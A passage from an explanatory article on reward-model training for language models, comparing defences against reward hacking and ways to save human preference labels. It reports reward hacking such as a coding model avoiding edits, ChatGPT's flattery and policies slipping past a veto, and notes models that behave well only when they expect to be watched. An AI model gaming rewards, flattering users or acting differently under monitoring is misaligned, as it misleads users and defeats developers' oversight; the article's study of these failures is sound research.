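| KL limit or early stopping | A reference model and a trusted way to tell when quality has peaked | The limit also prevents real improvements |
| Ensemble of reward models | More computing power for every score, but no new labels | All the models may share a mistake |
| Refitting | New human labels on the policy's latest responses | Raters may approve of the exploit |
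| Several rewards | Labels or criteria for each goal, and a rule for combining them | A gain on one goal can hide a loss on another |
| Live monitoring | Real users or attentive staff, and measures that training doesn't use | Users meet the problem first |

A KL limit is the easiest defence, and it also works when a developer trains directly on comparisons, though less reliably with stored responses. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the policy's score from the reward model at a given KL divergence, but the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, although they thought this might depend on their training settings. Either way, the developer still has to find where the true reward peaks, and that takes judgements from a source other than the reward model.

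An ensemble uses several reward models instead of one and gives less weight to a response's scores when they disagree. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but it can miss mistakes the models share. If raters usually preferred longer answers, for example, every model trained on their choices may overrate length. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

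Refitting deals with the cause of the worst errors, which is that the policy has moved away from the responses people judged. Gao's team used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds and refits the reward model after each, the final true reward rises by

β × d × log k

In the made-up example, where the true reward peaked at 3.1, four rounds of refitting would raise it to 7.4 at the same d. This is very optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. Wolf's simulation of refitting found smaller gains after the third round. Refitting also doesn't remove the random errors that α captures, and it can make things worse if the raters are the weak point, because they will label flattering or misleading answers as good in each new batch.

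Using several rewards helps only if the developer combines them carefully. OpenAI had many reward signals, and adding one changed the balance among the rest. A veto is stricter than a weighted sum, because no amount of user approval can make up for a failed safety check. But the policy then has an incentive to find behaviour that the veto misses, as it did in the booking experiment.

Live monitoring can reveal exploits that nobody predicted. Cursor's staff noticed on a chart that Composer was avoiding edits, and ChatGPT's users exposed the flattery within days. For monitoring to help, the measure has to be independent of the reward, and people have to act on what they see. OpenAI didn't act when its testers raised doubts. Monitoring may work less well on models like those Højmark and colleagues tested. If a model treats the monitor as another grader, it may behave well whenever it expects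 to be watched.

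## How many human labels each method needs

Refitting a reward model takes new human labels every round, and those labels are expensive. On a small budget, the best method is the one that reaches a given quality with the least labeling time. This depends on how long each label takes as well as how many are needed, so a method that needs half as many labels saves nothing if each one takes twice as long. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large comparison dataset that people and AI models built together, one human comparison took anywhere from 10 seconds to five minutes.

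Papers also differ in what they count as a label. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies pairs whose winner is the best of N responses. Finding the best of eight in a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons but adds only one pair to the dataset. The paper recommends this extra effort when human labels are scarce, partly because people can quickly pick the best of several images. For long written answers, a rater would have to read eight instead of two.

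Ideally, a comparison of methods would hold rater hours, prompts and computing power fixed. Most experiments fix only the number of labels and let computing power vary. That is reasonable for a developer with plenty of processors and few raters, but it favours methods that use a lot of computation per label, such as training against a reward model.

### Eight hundred translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) ran a small experiment that tested both approaches on real human ratings. They took a German–English translation model trained on general text and tried to adapt it to TED talks. Sixteen people rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 people compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely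 a translation's wording matches a human one.

| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 |
| Human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to the comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to the ratings | 28.1 |
| An exact score for every new translation | 32.5 |

The score rose by 0.5 points when the policy learned directly from the ratings and by 1.1 points when it learned through a reward model. Direct training gained less because the policy overfit to a very small set of examples, not because the ratings were noisy. When the researchers replaced the human ratings with exact scores for the stored translations, direct training still gained only 0.5 points.

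But to keep the reward model from overfitting too, the team also trained it on 90,000 other translations, which a program had scored against human-written ones. About 80% of its training examples came from this set. The policy trained against the reward model also wrote five new translations of each sentence, whereas the other policy saw only the stored ones. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can make 800 ratings more useful, but not how much of the benefit came from the ratings themselves.

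It also gives some support to rating scales, which looked worse than comparisons in other studies. Raters agreed with each other about equally in both tasks, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on ratings rose to 0.28 after correcting for how harsh each rater was, which can't be done for comparisons. But the raters found comparing slightly easier.

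Careful ratings may be far more useful than careless ones. In an earlier project on an online shop, researchers including Kreutzer tried and failed to learn from about 148,000 star ratings that users gave to 70,000 translated product titles. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the largest saving in labels. They compared four methods that all use a reward model and start from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each method received one simulated human choice between two responses for each of up to 200,000 prompts.

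| Method | Who writes the responses | When the models change | Which two responses the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the choices | A random pair |
| Periodic | The latest policy | Retrained from scratch every 25,600 choices | A random pair |
| Online | The latest policy | Adjusted slightly every 64 choices | A random pair out of 16 responses |
| Online, guided by uncertainty | The latest policy | Adjusted slightly every 64 choices | The pair out of 16 responses that the reward model is least sure about |

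In the two online methods, the reward model increases the effect of each human choice. After every batch, the policy trains on the pairs that the rater saw. It also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt, and on two pairs for each of 64 new prompts that the rater never sees. For every pair the rater sees, the policy therefore trains on about three others that only the reward model has judged.

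Earlier forms of online RLHF improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the multiplier in each update. A hypothetical nudge of 0.02 would raise the likely winner's multiplier from +0.23 to +0.25 and its rival's from −0.23 to −0.21. Both responses end up slightly more probable than they otherwise would, which may counter the loss of probability that Razin's team found in direct training. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but produced a worse final policy.

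The researchers gave the reward model 100 extra scoring heads to find the pair on which it is most uncertain. A head is a small network that turns the reward model's internal representation of a response into a score. Each head starts with different random weights, some of which stay fixed during training. Training on the same choices makes the heads score familiar kinds of response similarly, but their scores still differ for unfamiliar ones. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the model's size.

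Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the chance that one response wins, and the rater sees the pair whose predictions vary most. If half the heads give response A a 90% chance of beating B and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is closer to the truth. If all the heads give it 50%, the rater's choice may be hard to predict, but the variance is zero because every head rates the two responses as about equally good. In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

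The uncertainty-guided method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. If people had supplied the labels at $0.67 each, the price Lee's team reported, the cost would have fallen from $134,000 to $13,400. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 human annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that pace, 20,000 labels take 7 to 10 weeks and 200,000 take well over a year. Online training also has to pause for raters after every batch, about 310 times for 20,000 labels, while the offline method can collect all its labels in advance.

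### The attempt without a reward model

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy from choices between fresh responses, with no reward model. Their best attempt used labels somewhat more efficiently than offline RLHF, which has a reward model but learns only from choices between the starting policy's responses. It was clearly less efficient than online RLHF, which uses both a reward model and fresh responses.

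This is close to a direct test of whether the reward model is necessary, because the same simulated rater supplied the labels in every case. But the paper barely describes the methods without a reward model. It doesn't specify a loss function or report how much tuning they received, whereas the team developed the four main methods by trial and error. Tuning made a large difference in Xu's experiments, so a better-tuned direct method might have narrowed the gap.

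The simulated rater is another weakness. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The reward models in the experiment assume the same formula, so the simulated choices were easier to fit than those of people, who get tired and contradict themselves. The simulator also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned its quirks would have scored well. The gain could be smaller with human raters.

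The paper's most striking figure is a prediction. The researchers fitted this curve to the results of offline RLHF and of the uncertainty-guided method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Extending both curves suggests a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, which would be as effective as a billion offline ones. The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels was measured in simulation, but the 1,000-fold gain is only a guess, because the experiments stopped at 200,000 labels and the prediction depends heavily on b. For the gain to grow from tenfold to 1,000-fold over that range, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the better method. If the true ratio is 1.8, the gain at a million labels falls to about 230-fold.

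### Ten thousand comparisons against a hundred thousand

Direct training can also save labels by using fresh responses. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on 10,000 stored comparisons, then tested adding fresh comparisons or starting with more stored ones. The chat score is the win rate on a version of Arena-Hard with weaker reference answers, and the knowledge score is an average over tests of reasoning, mathematics and facts.

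| Preference training | Chat | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 stored comparisons | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 stored comparisons | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 stored, then 1,000 fresh | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 stored, then 5,000 fresh | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 stored, then 10,000 fresh | 14.6 | 55.32 |

Adding 10,000 fresh comparisons worked about as well for chat as using 100,000 stored ones. The policy had used 20,000 comparisons in total by then, so it needed about a fifth as many labels, not a tenth. The fresh comparisons did not improve the knowledge score, perhaps because a policy can't learn new facts from its own responses.

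The policy generated five fresh responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a ranking model trained on other comparisons, picked the best and worst. No person labeled these responses. Humans had labeled about two thirds of the stored comparisons, and GPT-4 models had labeled the rest. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer can do without a learned judge, and the count leaves out the labels used to train PairRM. The differences are also small. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 15% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so even the gap between 12.7% and 14.9% could be partly luck.

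Yu and colleagues also tried to use fewer stored comparisons by selecting the best 10,000 with rules based on length, quality scores or variety. Training on 100,000 random comparisons beat every selection. Only the team's own rule was competitive with 10,000 random comparisons on both tests.

### Which pairs to ask about

Selecting pairs before labeling, based on an estimate of what each label would add, seems more promising. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 public language models. A reward model with an ensemble of scoring heads, much like Google DeepMind's, estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that score. The method then selected one pair per prompt for an AI judge to label, and trained the reward model on those labels before selecting the next batch.

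Their best selection rules favored pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. One rule draws a plausible score at random for every response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the labels. The policies were trained with DPO, which didn't use the reward model's scores, so the reward model saved labels only by helping to select which pairs to label.

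Lee and colleagues (2026) got no such saving in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used DPO on fresh responses and chose pairs without a separate reward model. Their method keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. With the same number of labels, policies of up to 7 billion parameters won no more comparisons than policies trained on random pairs, and each cycle of selecting, labeling and training took about 20 times as long.

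Active selection did prevent some large drops in accuracy. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general tests by 9.6 points on average, with wide variation between runs, while active selection barely changed it. Stronger models benefited much less. Win rates alone would not have shown these drops, since some policies won over 90% of comparisons according to a weak judge while losing more than 10 points of accuracy.

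Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned so much from pretraining that almost any pair of fresh responses is informative. That can't be the whole explanation, because choosing pairs by uncertainty helped Google DeepMind, whose policy was also a modern pretrained model. The way each team measured uncertainty may matter more. The spread of an ensemble's estimates indicates how reliable they are, whereas a single policy's implicit reward gives only one estimate and no indication of its reliability. Melikidze's team also chose from the responses of 30 models, which probably differ more than several responses from one policy.

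A theoretical paper recommends nearly the opposite of looking for large differences. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the most useful question is one whose answer is still in doubt. For every pair, they estimate the gap between the two scores and a range around it. If the whole range is above zero, the winner is already clear, however wide the range. The next question goes to the pair whose range extends furthest past zero on both sides. Here are three made-up pairs:

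| Estimated gap | Range of the gap | Chance that the first response wins | Rule that would choose this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 73% to 99% | Widest range of the gap |
| 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 | 31% to 77% | Winner most in doubt (Zhao and Jun) |
| 5.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | 99.3% to 99.8% | Largest plausible gap (Melikidze and colleagues) |

The middle pair also has the widest range of predicted chances, so the ensemble at Google DeepMind would probably select it too. Zhao and Jun give an example in which focusing on uncertain pairs reduces the number of labels from the order of d / ε² to d + 1 / ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the size of the smallest gap. With 100 features and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is a drop from 10,000 labels to 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

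The rules conflict because they serve different purposes. A label on the middle pair improves the reward model most. A label on the last pair gives the reward model almost no information, since the outcome is nearly certain, but it gives DPO a clear example of a good answer and a bad one. One method in Melikidze's tests used no labels and instead treated a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. This worked well with DPO but not for other uses of the data. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model would affect the final policy, and accuracy has often been a poor predictor of that effect.

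Some popular rules for exploring new responses can waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes a case with one good response and two equally bad ones. An existing method favours the two bad responses because it is still uncertain how they compare with the good one. But raters are then given the two bad responses to compare with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this continues for about e^(R / β) / 2 comparisons, where R is the largest possible reward. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, that is about 11,000 comparisons to choose among three responses. They propose comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy instead.

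Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, find a related fault in methods that add a bonus to encourage exploration. With the usual KL penalty, a common form of the bonus has no effect on the policy. With several other penalties, it pulls the policy back towards responses the reference model already produces often. So asking people about fresh responses doesn't guarantee that their answers will be useful.

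### Adding new comparisons to old ones

Most developers already have some stored comparisons, so they need to know how many new ones to add. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, studied a direct method that trains on both, with a bonus for exploring. (Despite the shared name, it is not Song's HyPO.)

Their main result concerns rewards that depend on d features in a simple, linear way. With n comparisons, every method that uses only stored data or only new data must, in the worst case, fall short of the best policy by at least an amount of order √(d² / n). With stored data to build on, the shortfall after n new comparisons is at most of order

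√(d × d_new / n)

where d_new is the number of features that the stored comparisons cover badly. If there are 100 features and the stored data cover all but 10 of them well, the d² of 10,000 becomes 1,000, so a tenth as many new comparisons should be enough.

That calculation ignores constants, including a factor of R × e^(2R) in the guarantee for the combined method, where R is the largest possible reward. Even with R at 1, this multiplies the number of comparisons by about 55, which more than cancels the tenfold saving. The true requirement may be much lower. In a simulated task with 500 possible responses, the combined method started with 500 stored comparisons and did better than using only stored or only new data with the same total number of comparisons. Bose and colleagues did not test the method on a language model.

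The method saves labels without fitting a separate reward model. Shi's theorem about rewards that use only a few features predicts that fitting a reward model also reduces the number of labels needed, but no experiment has measured both savings with the same human raters.

### More prompts are not more labels

Asghari's team contrast their results with *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which they cite as evidence that current RLHF gains little from more preference data. Hou's team trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts while a fixed reward model scored the responses. The policies improved quickly at first on tests of mathematics and code, then hardly at all, although their reward kept rising. The extra prompts brought no new labels, so the result supports the narrower conclusion that more prompts can eventually add little when the reward model is fixed.

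Hou's team trained reward models on 5 to 40 solutions for each of 11,000 mathematics questions, and on 40 solutions per question for smaller sets of questions. The models got better at picking correct solutions as the data grew. For the same total number of solutions, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. The labels recorded whether an answer was right, so they were cleaner than human preferences. If the finding carries over to human preferences, a developer collecting 40,000 comparisons should get one for each of 40,000 prompts rather than four for each of 10,000.

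A larger reward model can also produce a better policy from the same labels. With four responses per prompt, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the policy's average score from 52.3 to 53.5, compared with 50.7 before RLHF. But the smaller reward model did better on a test of general preferences. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted to noise in the human choices.

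Adding prompts can make a policy worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this happened when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes it to a shortage of good prompts.

### Splitting a budget

A developer can also pay people to write good answers for the model to imitate. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares the two kinds of data and gives typical prices.

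| Source | One written answer | One comparison | Comparisons for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 | about 15,000 |
| GPT-4o, early 2025 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | about 9 million |

For most of the price ratios the paper tests, the best plan is to buy some written answers first and then spend more on comparisons. In mathematics, where a good answer looks very different from the untrained model's text, spending less than 10% of the budget on written answers was enough to make the later preference training much more effective. Without those answers, the comparisons would be used to train a model that doesn't yet write in the right form. Similarly, Sun's weak models gained little from their own responses.

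Finding the best split by trial and error would use up the budget. According to *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), developers can test different splits on a small model and apply the result to a larger one. In simulations with Llama models and mathematics problems, this approach still worked when written answers cost more than comparisons. The exact split mattered less as written answers became more expensive.

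Some tasks have a correct answer that an expert can supply. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) describes the choice between asking only which of two AI outputs is better, at a cost of 1, and also getting the correct answer, at a higher cost. If the comparison and the correct answer together cost 5, a budget of 1,000 buys 1,000 plain comparisons, 200 comparisons with correct answers, or a mixture such as 500 plain comparisons and 100 with correct answers.

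At these prices, an AI comparison costs about 600 times less than a human one, but supplementing a few human labels with millions of AI ones may add little if the data is unchecked. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model. The model improved steadily once the data was filtered and corrected, first with human annotators and then without them. The stage without annotators brought the largest gains, but it built on about nine months of human labeling, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison.
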